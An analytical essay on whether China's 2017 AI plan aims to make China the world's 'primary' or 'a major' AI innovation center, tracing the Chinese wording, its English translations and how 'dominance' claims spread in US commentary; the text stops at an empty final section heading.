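# China's 2030 AI goal: the world's "primary" or "a major" innovation center?

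## What the 2017 plan says in Chinese, and what the words allow

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划) sets out the Chinese government's goals for AI up to 2030. The State Council, China's cabinet, adopted it on 8 July 2017 as document no. 35 of that year and released it on 20 July. Its best-known line sets the goal of China becoming 世界主要人工智能创新中心 by 2030. The most cited English translation of this phrase is "the world's primary AI innovation center", while others use "a major" or "a leading" center. Readers still disagree about whether Beijing declared that it wanted to be first or to be among the leaders.

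In the notice that opens its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (新一代人工智能发展规划, 2017), the State Council tells provincial governments, ministries and agencies to carry out the plan. China Justice Observer's online catalog of Chinese law lists it as government policy, in an entry titled *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*. The plan's first readers were therefore Chinese officials, and its drafters did not need to consider which English article would fit. The second of its six parts sets the goals in three steps.

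| By | Standard for China's AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and applications in step with the world's advanced level | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level overall | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB |

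One trillion RMB was worth about $148 billion at the time, according to the State Council's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), a short English summary of the plan.

### The phrase, word by word

The disputed phrase appears in the 2030 step, right after the words about a world-leading level. It consists of 成为 (chéngwéi, "become"), 世界 (shìjiè, "world"), 主要 (zhǔyào, "main" or "major"), 人工智能 (réngōng zhìnéng, "artificial intelligence"), 创新 (chuàngxīn, "innovation") and 中心 (zhōngxīn, "center"). Word for word, it reads "become world main-or-major AI innovation center".

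Chinese has no articles, and its nouns normally have no plural ending. A bare noun after a verb can be definite or indefinite, and the reader infers which from context. An English translator can't leave this open in the same way, because "become world major AI innovation center" is ungrammatical, so any "a" or "the" in an English version is the translator's addition.

The argument therefore depends on 主要, and dictionaries allow both readings. The CC-CEDICT entry for *主要*, from a widely used Chinese–English dictionary, gives "main; principal; major; primary". Hanbook's *主要*, from another online dictionary, has examples that include "prime suspect" and "chief method" but also "major feature". The Concised Mandarin Chinese Dictionary's *主要*, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Education, defines the word in Chinese as 最重要的 ("most important") and lists 次要 ("secondary") as its opposite. That could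 mean China aims to be the single most important AI center in the world, but "most important" can also describe a group, as in "a country's most important cities". 主要 distinguishes what matters most from what is secondary, and how many things it covers depends on the noun and the context.

### The case for "a major"

The word occurs three times in the plan. It first appears in the opening part, in a passage on international competition, where the State Council writes that 世界主要发达国家 are treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security. The disputed phrase begins with the same four characters, 世界主要. In the opening part, they must refer to more than one country. The State Council Gazette's text (issue 22, 2017) has the same wording in both places. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the source of "primary" in the 2030 goal, translates the phrase in the opening part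 as "the world's major developed countries".

The end of the 2030 sentence also places China within a group. Success in AI is meant to lay a foundation for China to 跻身创新型国家前列, or join the front ranks of innovative countries. 跻身 means to work one's way into a company of others, and 前列 is literally the front rows. This national goal is older than the AI plan. Hu Angang, Liu Shenglong and Ren Hao (2017), scholars at Tsinghua University, quote Xi Jinping's version from a May 2016 speech, in which China was to enter the ranks of innovative countries by 2020, reach their front ranks by 2030, and become a world power in science and technology by the centenary of the People's Republic in 2049.

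A fair objection is that the front ranks in that sentence refer to the country's innovation as a whole, and a country can be first in one field while only among the leaders overall. China's leaders had allowed for such unevenness. The *Outline of the National Innovation-Driven Development Strategy*, which the Communist Party and the State Council issued in May 2016, includes the aim of pulling ahead in "certain strategic fields" by 2030, as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). AI could have been one of those fields.

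The objection does not apply to the third part of the plan, where the State Council uses the same expression about AI itself. The research tasks there are to ensure that the level of China's AI science and technology joins the world's front ranks (跻身世界前列). One of the detailed targets for 2030 is similarly modest, calling for China to have "important influence" (重要影响) in international AI research. That target would be odd if the plan meant China to be the field's single center.

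### The case for "the main"

In many of its most common uses, 主要 refers to a single item. The standard example is 主要矛盾, which Youdao's Chinese–English dictionary entry *主要* translates as "principal contradiction". In Chinese Marxism, this is the one conflict that shapes all the others in a given period. The Party names only one at a time for Chinese society, so "a major contradiction" would be a mistranslation.

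In the plan's step for 2025, AI is to 成为 ("become") the 主要动力 of industrial upgrading and economic transformation, which DigiChina's translators translated as "the main driving force". The 2030 phrase has the same structure, with the same verb followed by 主要 and a noun that refers to one thing. A reader who accepts "the main" for 2025 therefore has some reason to accept it for 2030. But this is weak evidence, because "a major driving force" is also a possible translation and may be the more sensible one, since few economists would expect AI to outweigh every other source of growth in China by 2025.

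Defenders of "the main" can also reply that 主要 has to cover several countries in 世界主要发达国家, because there are many developed countries. Nothing forces a plural reading in the 2030 goal, which is about China alone and a single center. The opening passage therefore shows that 世界主要 *can* mean "the world's major", but leaves open whether it does in the goal. This reply seems right, but it only removes an argument for "a major", since one country can still be one of several major centers.

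### Words the drafters did not use

The drafters could have claimed first place more plainly with 第一 ("first"), 最大 ("largest") or 首要 ("foremost"). They could also have made a lesser claim clear by adding 之一 ("one of") at the end, which would have produced "one of the world's main AI innovation centers."

Little follows from the absence of 首要 in the 2030 goal, because the word normally describes tasks and problems and would sound strange before "center". 最大 ("largest") would have made the goal about size. The absence of 第一 ("first") is more interesting, because the plan uses the word elsewhere. By 2020 the competitiveness of China's AI industry is to enter the 国际第一方阵, the international "first echelon", and in the future economy data and knowledge are to be the 第一要素, the first factor of growth. Neither phrase ranks China first, since an echelon has many members and the second phrase describes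 data and knowledge. The plan does record that China was already second in the world (世界第二) in international AI papers and in patents granted, but it gives no rank for 2030.

This counts only a little against "the main", because the missing 之一 counts the other way. Official Chinese uses 之一 freely to limit claims, although using it in a national goal would make the goal less stirring. A simpler explanation for both absences is that the drafters had a ready-made formula and may not have weighed synonyms at all.

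### The same formula in science policy

The wording comes from the 2016 innovation strategy, whose goal for 2050 is for China to become 世界主要科学中心. CSET translates this as "one of the world's main centers of science". The 2030 AI goal uses the same phrase, with "AI innovation" in place of "science".

Xi used the same words in a speech to China's academies of sciences and engineering on 28 May 2018, and this speech has an official English text. In that text, *Make China a Global Center for Science and Innovation* (Xi, 2021), from the authorized English edition of his speeches, he calls on China to become "a major world center for science and innovation". The state news agency Xinhua had already used "a major world center" in its report on the day of the speech, *Xi calls for building China into world science and technology leader* (2018). The Party journal *Qiushi* published the speech in March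 2021, and a report on this in the state-run Global Times, *President Xi calls for efforts to build China into the world's major* (2021), had "the world's major science center" in its headline and "one of the world's major science centers" in its text.

Translators outside China mostly chose the reading with a single main center. *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (Xi, 2021), DigiChina's translation of the speech, uses "primary" in its title and "the world's main center of science" in its body. *Xi speech reminds cadres that China is staying the course*, from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, also uses "the world's main scientific center". DigiChina's translation of the speech doesn't independently support its use of "primary" in the AI plan, because three of the plan's four translators worked on the speech translation and the fourth edited it. Ben Murphy,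 another of the speech's translators, also edited the CSET translation that uses "one of the world's main centers". The same specialist thus worked on translations with both readings of one phrase, which is about what one would expect if the Chinese is ambiguous.

The official English version of the speech shows how the Chinese state's own translators read the formula, and it is the best evidence for "a major" outside the plan. It was meant for foreigners, and Beijing has an obvious interest in sounding less threatening abroad, but caution alone probably doesn't explain the choice of "a major". The official text also says China is striving to "catch up with and eventually surpass advanced countries", where DigiChina's translation describes China moving from following others, to running alongside them, to becoming a leader in important fields. The speech is about science in general and came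 ten months after the plan, so it can't settle what the State Council meant in 2017.

### The ambition in the rest of the text

The plan's goals are ambitious whichever word a translator picks, and they rise with each target date. For 2020, China is only to keep pace with a level described as 先进 ("advanced"). For 2025, some technologies and applications are to be 领先 ("leading"). For 2030, AI theory, technology and applications are to be 领先 总体 ("overall"). DigiChina's translation leaves out 总体, which makes the goal sound slightly more sweeping than it is, because a country can lead overall and still trail in some branches. More than one country or company can also reach a "world-leading level". The State Council expected China to have several globally leading AI companies by 2020, and it considered Chinese speech and visual recognition to be world-leading already in 2017.

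Other expressions in the plan describe positions that are harder for countries to share. The opening paragraph lists building a 先发优势, a "first-mover advantage", in AI as one of the plan's purposes. A later passage calls on China to lead the world in new trends in AI development. One target for 2030 is to occupy the 制高点, the "commanding heights", of AI technology. The term is military and refers to ground from which one side overlooks the other. Someone who reads 主要 as "the main" can fairly say that these expressions suit a country that wants to be ahead of everyone.

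The plan's closest term to "dominance", however, is 主导权, the power to lead or dominate, which it uses to describe what developed countries are seeking in a new round of technological competition. For China, the plan uses 战略主动, the "strategic initiative". Claims that the plan announces an aim to dominate AI worldwide therefore need evidence other than these terms.

In the plan, the State Council also acknowledges that China's AI still lags behind that of developed countries overall and lacks major original results. It cites large gaps in areas including basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips, key equipment and software. It adds that research institutes and companies have not yet built an ecosystem or supply chain with international influence, and that the supply of top talent falls far short of demand.

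These weaknesses also weaken the argument that the goal must be "the main" center because "a major center" would have been too easy. China was already second in papers and patents, so it could arguably have called itself a major center in 2017. But by the State Council's own account, China produced a great deal of AI research but little of the original work, and few of the chips and algorithms, on which other countries' research relied. It would have been hard for China to become, within thirteen years, one of the few places that the rest of the field depends on. Just before the disputed phrase, the plan also calls for a world-leading level overall, and that demand would remain even if the drafters had left 主要 out.

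## The English versions, from July 2017 on

The Chinese government and its press published the first English versions of the 2030 goal on the evening of the plan's release, and none used "primary" or "major". The State Council's English website gave the goal as "a global innovation center in this field". Zhang (2017) wrote in the state-run China Daily article *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence* that the country would become "an innovation center of artificial intelligence". Two days later, China Daily (2017) used "an AI innovation center" in another report.

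These short news summaries left out 主要, which understates the goal. Other organizations still repeated the government's wording. *China issues guidelines on developing AI*, from the Chinese financial news service Yicai Global, used it on 21 July. The British Council, which promotes British education and culture abroad, used it later that year in a note on AI courses in Chinese schools.

"Major" appeared on 22 July, when Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) gave the target as "a major center for AI innovation". This version was still ambitious, since the same sentence adds "leading the world in AI technology and applications". Xinhua also reported that Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, said the plan did not aim to challenge the international status of certain countries. Officials were evidently thinking about foreign reactions within two days, so a skeptical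 reader may suspect that Xinhua chose "a major" to calm them. That is hard to test, but the Chinese government had already used the indefinite article on the first evening, when there was hardly any foreign reaction.

Xinhua has since varied its wording, even within one article. *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (2024) opens with China building itself into "a major global AI innovation center", but two paragraphs later gives the plan's target as becoming "the world's major AI innovation center". Nothing in the article suggests that the writer meant two different goals. Chinese writers of English often have difficulty with "a" and "the", and the second version follows the Chinese word order more closely. A single "a" or "the" in the Chinese state's English texts is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing wants.

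### Reporters and translators outside the mainland

Reporters elsewhere had to write their own English versions quickly, and these differed from the start. Mcdonald (2017), in *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030*, an Associated Press report of 21 July, quoted the plan as saying that China would "become a principal world center for artificial intelligence innovation". Mcdonald also used the phrase "a global leader", while the South China Morning Post's *World dominance in three steps* paraphrased the goal as becoming "the global leader in the field".

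The word "premier" came from American commentary. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, published in The Diplomat, Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, wrote that China intended to become the "premier global AI innovation center". She clearly meant first place, because the article later mentions China's "continued primacy in AI".

Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* also uses "the world's premier", in quotation marks, as if quoting the plan. The text must be from July 2017, although the article's web address contains a December date. It describes the plan as "released Thursday", and 20 July 2017 was a Thursday. It also dates the Obama White House's October 2016 report on AI to "nine months ago".

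Two groups translated the whole plan. DigiChina's version, published on 1 August, has "the world's primary AI innovation center". The Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), by Flora Sapio, Weiming Chen and Adrian Lo, has "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world". It gives the date of the Chinese document but not of the translation.

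The table lists these versions by date, without the copies and the paraphrases.

| Date | Source | Words | Article | Adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2017 | State Council | "a global innovation center in this field" | a | none for 主要 |
| 20 July 2017 | Zhang, China Daily | "an innovation center of artificial intelligence" | an | none |
| 21 July 2017 | Mcdonald, Associated Press | "a principal world center for artificial intelligence innovation" | a | principal |
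| 22 July 2017 | Xinhua | "a major center for AI innovation" | a | major |
| 22 July 2017 | China Daily | "an AI innovation center" | an | none |
| Late July 2017 | Kania, The Diplomat | the "premier global AI innovation center"; "the world's premier AI innovation center" | the; the world's | premier |
| Late July 2017 | Axios | "the world's premier artificial intelligence innovation center" | the world's | premier |
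| 1 August 2017 | DigiChina | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | the world's | primary |
| 2017, day unknown | The Foundation for Law and International Affairs | "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world" | the | major |
| 6 April 2024 | Xinhua | "a major global AI innovation center"; "the world's major AI innovation center" | a; the world's | major |

### Why the article matters as much as the adjective

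Most of the argument over the translation is about the adjective. "Primary", "principal" and "main" rank one thing above others, while "major" only means that something is important. "Premier" can also mean first in rank, but people use it loosely as praise too, so a city can have several premier hotels.

The article can matter more than the adjective. In English, a possessive such as "the world's" replaces the article and makes the phrase definite, so "the world's primary AI innovation center" means "the primary AI innovation center of the world". A definite phrase with a singular noun normally refers to one thing, so English speakers hear a claim to sole first place. "A primary AI innovation center" leaves room for others, just as a primary cause of an illness need not be the only one.

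Mcdonald's 2017 version, "a principal world center", uses a strong adjective, but the indefinite article allows for several such centers. The foundation's version from the same year, "the major [...] center of the world", sounds like a claim to be the only one because it uses the definite article, even though the adjective is weak. Its translators may not have meant that, since their English has many slips, such as "techologies" and "systeic".

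Before a plural noun, "the world's" doesn't imply that there is only one of something, as in DigiChina's "the world's major developed countries". CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) also uses a plural. It is a translation of the document in which China's Education Ministry told universities how to carry out the 2017 plan. By 2030, universities are to be the main force behind building "the world's main AI innovation centers". The translator probably chose the plural, just as a translator would choose "a" or "the". The plural avoids claiming a single center, but it isn't clearly more modest, because all of those centers could be in China.

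Word order probably explains some of the definite versions. In the Chinese, 世界 ("world") comes directly before 主要, and "the world's primary" or "the world's major" keeps that order. An indefinite phrase requires rearranging the words, as Mcdonald did by moving "world" after the adjective. A translator who stays close to the Chinese can therefore imply that China aims to be the only center without having decided that the plan means this. The choice of "primary" over "major" is harder to explain by word order.

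### DigiChina's translators and their choices

Four China specialists made the DigiChina version: Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Kania. John Costello, a fellow at New America, the Washington think tank where DigiChina began, commented on the text. The four finished translating the long, technical document within twelve days of its release. In their introduction, they took responsibility for any errors and gave Webster's e-mail address for comments.

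Where English needed a word that the Chinese lacked, the translators often put it in square brackets, as in "[China's] entrance into the ranks of innovative nations". They did not bracket the words that make the 2030 goal definite. Hardly any translator would, since a text with every article in brackets would be unreadable, but a reader without Chinese can't tell that "the" in the goal was the translators' decision.

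The translators also used the indefinite article when they thought it fitted. Later in the same sentence, they wrote that China is to become "a leading innovation-style nation". This might suggest that they saw a real difference between the two goals and meant "the world's primary" literally. But it is weak evidence, because the Chinese wording of the second goal, "front ranks", rules out a single leading country.

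The translators' own commentary was more cautious than their translation. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) contains three essays alongside the translation and has "Lead" in quotation marks in its title. The introduction quotes "the world's primary AI innovation center" and calls the plan's ambitions grandiose. Creemers then compares the plan to a wish list for Santa and warns against seeing it merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination". In Creemers's view, its drafters were mostly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare for an aging population.

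Triolo and Webster asked what leadership in AI would consist of. Many applications depend on data from one language, culture or place, so a Chinese company with the world's best language software for Chinese users might be unable to sell it in other languages. They expected Chinese efforts to be "among the world leaders in several types of AI applications by 2030", but doubted that it made much sense to speak of one nation leading in AI generally. The quotation marks around "Lead" fit these doubts, but seem to concern the idea of leading in AI rather than the translation of 主要.

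Kania's essay gives another version of the goal, saying that China wants to become a "premier innovation center" in AI science and technology. Within about two weeks, Kania had written "the premier", "the world's premier" and "a premier", and had been credited on a text that used "the world's primary". The essay describes China's ambitions as no less impressive than the article in The Diplomat does, and it raises the possibility of China surpassing the United States. Kania probably did not think that the choice between "a" and "the" would affect how readers understood Chinese policy.

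DigiChina republished the translation in October 2018 with a note by Webster. It changed only the feedback e-mail address and the plan's title, which went from "Next Generation" to "New Generation" to match the project's other work. The translation still said "primary", but Webster's note concerns only consistency in the title, so the republication does not show that the translators had reconsidered and confirmed the word.

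Neither the introduction to the translation nor the essays explain "primary", and none of the four seems to have commented publicly on the word since. Their later writing describes the goal in different ways. Triolo, one of the translators, returned to the plan with a co-author in New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). Its introduction repeats "world's primary AI innovation center" and calls the goal attention-grabbing. The main text describes a push for "some kind of 'leadership' in AI" and rejects reports that China had already overtaken the United States. Yet a table in the same essay sums up the plan as a roadmap for China "to dominate AI sector globally by 2030", which is a much stronger claim than "primary".

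*AI Policy and China*, a later DigiChina report, uses "world-leading level" instead of the disputed phrase to describe the 2030 ambition, so the question of how to translate 主要 does not arise. The report also suggests that the plan's drafters might admit that their targets were educated guesses.

### How "primary" spread

DigiChina's translation was useful to journalists and officials who wanted to quote the plan in English because it was complete, free, early and the work of known specialists. By spring 2018, a course page at Florida State University's computer science department had a copy of the original PDF, New America's *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). In 2021, the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reissued the translation as *In Their Own Words*, crediting DigiChina, New America and Stanford. The translators chose the words "the" and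 "primary", although the new title suits the plan as a whole. In April 2026, the notes to policy researcher Kyle Chan's written testimony for a US House committee on China still linked to DigiChina's text.

The foundation's translation also had some readers, and Spain's public innovation agency, CDTI, has a copy on its website. The translation's phrase "the major" did not become as widely used.

The word "primary" also appears in *National New Generation AI Plan*, an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which lists as an objective "to become the 'primary' center for AI innovation by 2030". The entry, last updated in April 2023, does not credit a translator for this line, but DigiChina's translation is the likely source, because the entry puts "primary" in quotation marks and no other version from 2017 uses that word. Further down,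 the entry describes China as becoming "the global centre for AI technologies", without "primary", and reaching the world's leading levels in "all" AI theories, technologies and applications, where the Chinese has only "overall".

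## From "innovation center" to "dominance", 2017 to 2021

The claim that China planned to dominate AI appeared eleven days before DigiChina used the word "primary". On 21 July 2017, the day after the plan's release, the South China Morning Post headlined its report "World dominance in three steps". A copy in an online forum's *Chinese Economics Thread* gives the publication time as 1:28pm. In the article itself, the reporter wrote only of China leading the field. The headline is unlikely to reflect hostility to China, because the newspaper belongs to Alibaba, one of the Chinese companies that were investing heavily in AI.

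MIT Technology Review used the word on the same day. Knight (2017), in *China Plans to Use Artificial Intelligence to Gain Global Economic Dominance*, wrote that under the plan "AI should lay the foundation for China's economic dominance" by 2030. The 2030 sentence in the Chinese text, which Knight linked to, does end with a foundation, but it is for China's entry into the front ranks of innovative countries and its rise to become a 经济强国, an "economic power". "Economic dominance" is probably an exaggeration of that term, in which case it does not come from 主要.

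Other reporters used "dominance" for the position of the United States. The Reuters report *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges U.S. dominance* (Cadell and Jourdan, 2017) described the plan as a challenge to American companies such as Google and Microsoft. This usage equated leading with dominating, which made it easy to read China's plan to take the lead as a plan to dominate.

### From "center" to "leader"

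The change from "innovation center" to "leader" was even faster. On 20 July, the New York Times reported in *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030* that China planned to become "the world leader" in AI and surpass its rivals. The Associated Press used the cautious "a principal world center" for the disputed phrase, but its headline still announced a "goal of AI leadership". The reference to a world-leading level in the first half of the 2030 sentence was evidently enough to prompt that headline. DigiChina later gave the same explanation for the foreign reaction, recalling that governments and markets took notice when China announced its ambition to reach a "world-leading level".

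With "leader", the choice between "a" and "the" matters again, because many countries can reach a world-leading level but only one can be *the* world leader. Some writers kept the looser sense. For example, Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* refers to China becoming "a global leader in AI by 2030". The word "primary" in DigiChina's translation may have encouraged others to write "the", although the New York Times and the South China Morning Post did so before that translation existed.

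Later writers also changed the noun. The CSET report *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) described the plan as "aimed at making China the world's leading AI power by 2030". A "power" is a state with influence over others, not just a place where new work happens, and no translation of 主要 accounts for that change. Hannas and colleagues did draw on the plan's text. They took its phrase "first-mover advantage" to imply an ever-widening gap between China and less capable countries, on the assumption that AI will be able to produce better versions of itself. That is a serious reason for concern, but it rests on a phrase other than "innovation center" and on a forecast about the technology.

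### Schmidt's summary of the plan

In September 2017, Foreign Policy published *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future*, by Gregory Allen, a researcher on AI and national security, and Elsa Kania, one of DigiChina's four translators. The word "dominate" appears only in the title, and magazine editors often write titles. Allen and Kania wrote that the plan "calls for exceeding all other nations in AI by 2030", but they did not quote the disputed phrase. An English translation is unlikely to explain their reading, because Kania had worked from the Chinese.

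Their main subject was American policy. They found the plan strikingly similar to three AI reports the Obama administration had published in 2016, and complained that the Trump administration wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's funding for AI research by 10 percent, to $175 million.

The best-known version of the dominance claim came from Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and of a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. He spoke on 1 November 2017 at a conference of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he had read China's strategy and found it "pretty simple". He said the Chinese would have caught up by 2020, would be "better than us" by 2025, and would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030.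 He then told the audience that the Chinese government had said this.

"Caught up" is a fair summary of the 2020 target, but for 2025 the State Council wanted only some technologies and applications to be world-leading, and it did not measure any target against the United States. Schmidt's exaggeration began with the 2025 target, which does not mention a world innovation center, so using "a major" instead of "primary" would not have prevented it.

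Schmidt didn't quote a translation. DigiChina's was the obvious one for an American to read, so its "primary" may have contributed to "dominate" in the final step of his summary of the plan. But he also asked whether Americans weren't "the ones in charge of AI dominance", which suggests that the word came from the idea of the United States losing its place to China. His own forecast was milder than his summary. He expected the two countries to be at about the same level in five years, "possibly", and found it hard to see how China could have moved ahead by then.

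Some press coverage went further than the speech. The Washington Examiner ran the headline "Google: China's military plans to 'dominate' artificial intelligence", but Schmidt had been describing a government plan and AI industries, and "dominate" was his word, not China's. The newspaper also reported that China aimed to overtake the United States as soon as 2020. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) stayed closer to the speech and mentioned that Schmidt disliked the term "arms race".

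A month later, Gregory Allen, who had helped to prepare the CNAS transcript, built on the speech in a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*. He wrote that Chinese dominance of AI and its military uses was "not only credible but likely" without a massive shift in American policy. This forecast did not depend on what the State Council had declared. When describing the plan, Allen wrote that China would lead the world by 2025, although the plan's date was 2030.

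The phrase also appeared in academic writing. *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2020), a paper on China's AI industry, opens with Schmidt's three steps.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Schmidt returned to the subject as chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member body that advised Congress and the White House. Its final report came out in March 2021. In the opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans". They also took seriously China's aim of overtaking the United States as "the world's AI leader" within ten years. The commission added in its *Final Report Executive Summary* that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to do so if current trends did not change.

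The letter was more careful than Schmidt's speech. It doesn't use "dominate" or the disputed phrase, and it calls China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. The commission still used its own wording when it described the goal as overtaking the United States, but that wording was reasonable, since to reach a world-leading level overall, a country has to match or pass whoever is ahead.

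News coverage returned to the stronger word. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) used "dominate" only in the headline and quoted the commission's sentence about surpassing the United States. O'Meara's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2019) has a line under the title saying that China wants its AI industry to be "dominant by 2030". Headline writers' need for short, strong verbs explains many of the examples better than any theory about translation.

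### Who quoted "primary"

The best evidence that the word mattered comes from Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology. In MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), he quoted the goal of becoming the "world's primary AI innovation center" and wrote that it "turned heads within the global tech elite". He reported that Schmidt cited the plan as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States, and that senior military figures and AI entrepreneurs used it as evidence that their country was losing a new "space race". The retired general John R. Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain had made that comparison in Foreign Policy. Sheehan's account shows that people used the goal to raise the alarm, but not that they would have reacted differently to "a major".

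Sheehan himself was not alarmed by the word. He took the goal to mean becoming "the clear world leader" but thought most foreign readers were focusing on the wrong part of the plan. In English, the section on goals has 530 words and the section on tasks has 6,704. Sheehan argued that a Chinese mayor could do little with the goals but could win promotion by picking a task, such as smart parcel sorting, and delivering it. He therefore saw the plan as closer to a "wish list" than to orders from Beijing.

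In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Jeffrey Ding (2018) of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute also used "primary" in his own translation, and took it to mean "achieving primacy in AI innovation". He knew DigiChina's version, so the two are not fully independent. Yet he listed the idea that China was winning an AI arms race among four common myths. His index of AI potential, based on hardware, data, research and the commercial sector, gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33. China was ahead only in data, which would have had to count more than four times as much as each of the other factors to make the scores equal. Ding called the index a first estimate.

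DigiChina's translators, Creemers and colleagues, had also warned against seeing the plan as a bid for world domination. They thought the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, had used the plan to stay relevant, and that the drafters had included some terms merely to keep other parts of the bureaucracy happy. Both would be further reasons not to put too much weight on one phrase.

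The table sets out what each writer or speaker made of the goal and which translation of the disputed phrase, if any, they quoted.

| Date | Source | Restatement | Translation quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2017 | South China Morning Post | "World dominance" (headline) | none |
| 21 July 2017 | Knight | "economic dominance" | none |
| 8 September 2017 | Gregory Allen and Kania, *China Is Using America’s Own Plan to Dominate the Future* | "Dominate" (title); "exceeding all other nations" | none |
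| 1 November 2017 | Schmidt, in the CNAS transcript | "dominate the industries of AI" | none |
| 4 December 2017 | Allen | dominance "not only credible but likely" | none |
| 12 February 2018 | Sheehan, for MacroPolo | "the clear world leader" | "primary" |
| March 2018 | Ding | "achieving primacy in AI innovation" | "primary" (his own) |
| March 2021 | Schmidt and Work | "the world's AI leader" | none |
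| July 2022 | Hannas and colleagues | "the world's leading AI power" | none |

Two people in the table quoted "primary", and neither wrote or spoke of dominance. There is at least one exception outside the table. The New America essay of February 2018, which Paul Triolo co-wrote, has "primary" in the text and "dominate" in a summary table. Triolo knew the Chinese text, so an English word is very unlikely to have misled him.

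The word "primary" can explain why careful readers such as Sheehan and Ding understood the goal as a single first place. It may also have made Schmidt's last step seem natural. It can't explain the headlines of 21 July, which came before that wording. Nor can it explain the change from being first to dominating, since a city can be a country's primary center for film-making without controlling what other cities produce.

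### Other causes of the alarm

Comparisons with the Cold War probably did more. In 1957, the Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked the United States into spending heavily on science, and Schmidt told the CNAS audience that "this is that moment". The comparison was first used for China's alarm at an American success, and China's response to that success then alarmed Washington. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game played in China for thousands of years. Ding reports that two professors who advised on the 2017 plan called this a "Sputnik moment" for the Chinese government.

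Only one side can come first in a space race, and some people expected the winner of an AI race to take everything. Allen and Husain's *The Next Space Race Is Artificial Intelligence* quotes Vladimir Putin's prediction that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". A reader who believes this will take "leader" to mean "dominant", so the choice between "primary" and "a major" will hardly matter to them.

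The trade conflict explains the start of this shift less well, because the tariff war began only in 2018. But economic mistrust was older. In August 2017, Kania noted that Chinese investments in Silicon Valley's AI start-ups were fueling a debate about stricter government reviews of such deals. Brookings pointed out that China's official talk of "military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology between companies and the armed forces, caused further unease.

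Companies and defense bodies also had something to gain. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this back to 2017, when the defense contractor Booz Allen and a think tank sponsored an article in The Atlantic that compared AI to the space race. That year, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an AI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American facial recognition work would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

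Schmidt also had such interests. Fortune (2020) pointed to his large holding in Alphabet and his investments in AI start-ups, and wrote that he and some politicians "appear to be stoking fears about China's dominance" to win more public funding. The commission he led included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, and it recommended $40 billion for federal AI research. In 2017, Schmidt had openly said that he wanted more research funding and easier immigration for scientists, and that he did not care whether fear or leadership brought these about.

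Such interests explain why people repeated the claim, but they don't make it false or insincere. Schmidt may have wanted the money because he believed the threat was real.

### The case that the ambition was real

After four trips to China in the second half of 2018, Gregory Allen wrote in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that prevailing American views of China's AI efforts were far from the facts. But he also concluded that Xi and other leaders believed China "should pursue global leadership in AI technology".

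Allen's evidence did not depend on the word 主要. At a Politburo study session in October 2018, Xi had called for China to march "in the front ranks" of AI theory and to occupy "the high ground" in core technologies. The first phrase leaves more room for other countries than the second. A Tsinghua University study from the same year described AI as a race of "two giants", China and the United States. Ding had found a similar outlook in a book by researchers from Tencent and a government institute, who wanted China to go from following others in AI to "setting the pace".

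Allen put equal weight on a second aim, ending China's dependence on foreign technology. Xi told the Politburo that core AI technologies must be "firmly grasped in our own hands". This goal suits a country that feels vulnerable, and it would make sense whether China hoped to be the only main center of AI or one of several.

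## The dispute over the wording in 2025 and 2026

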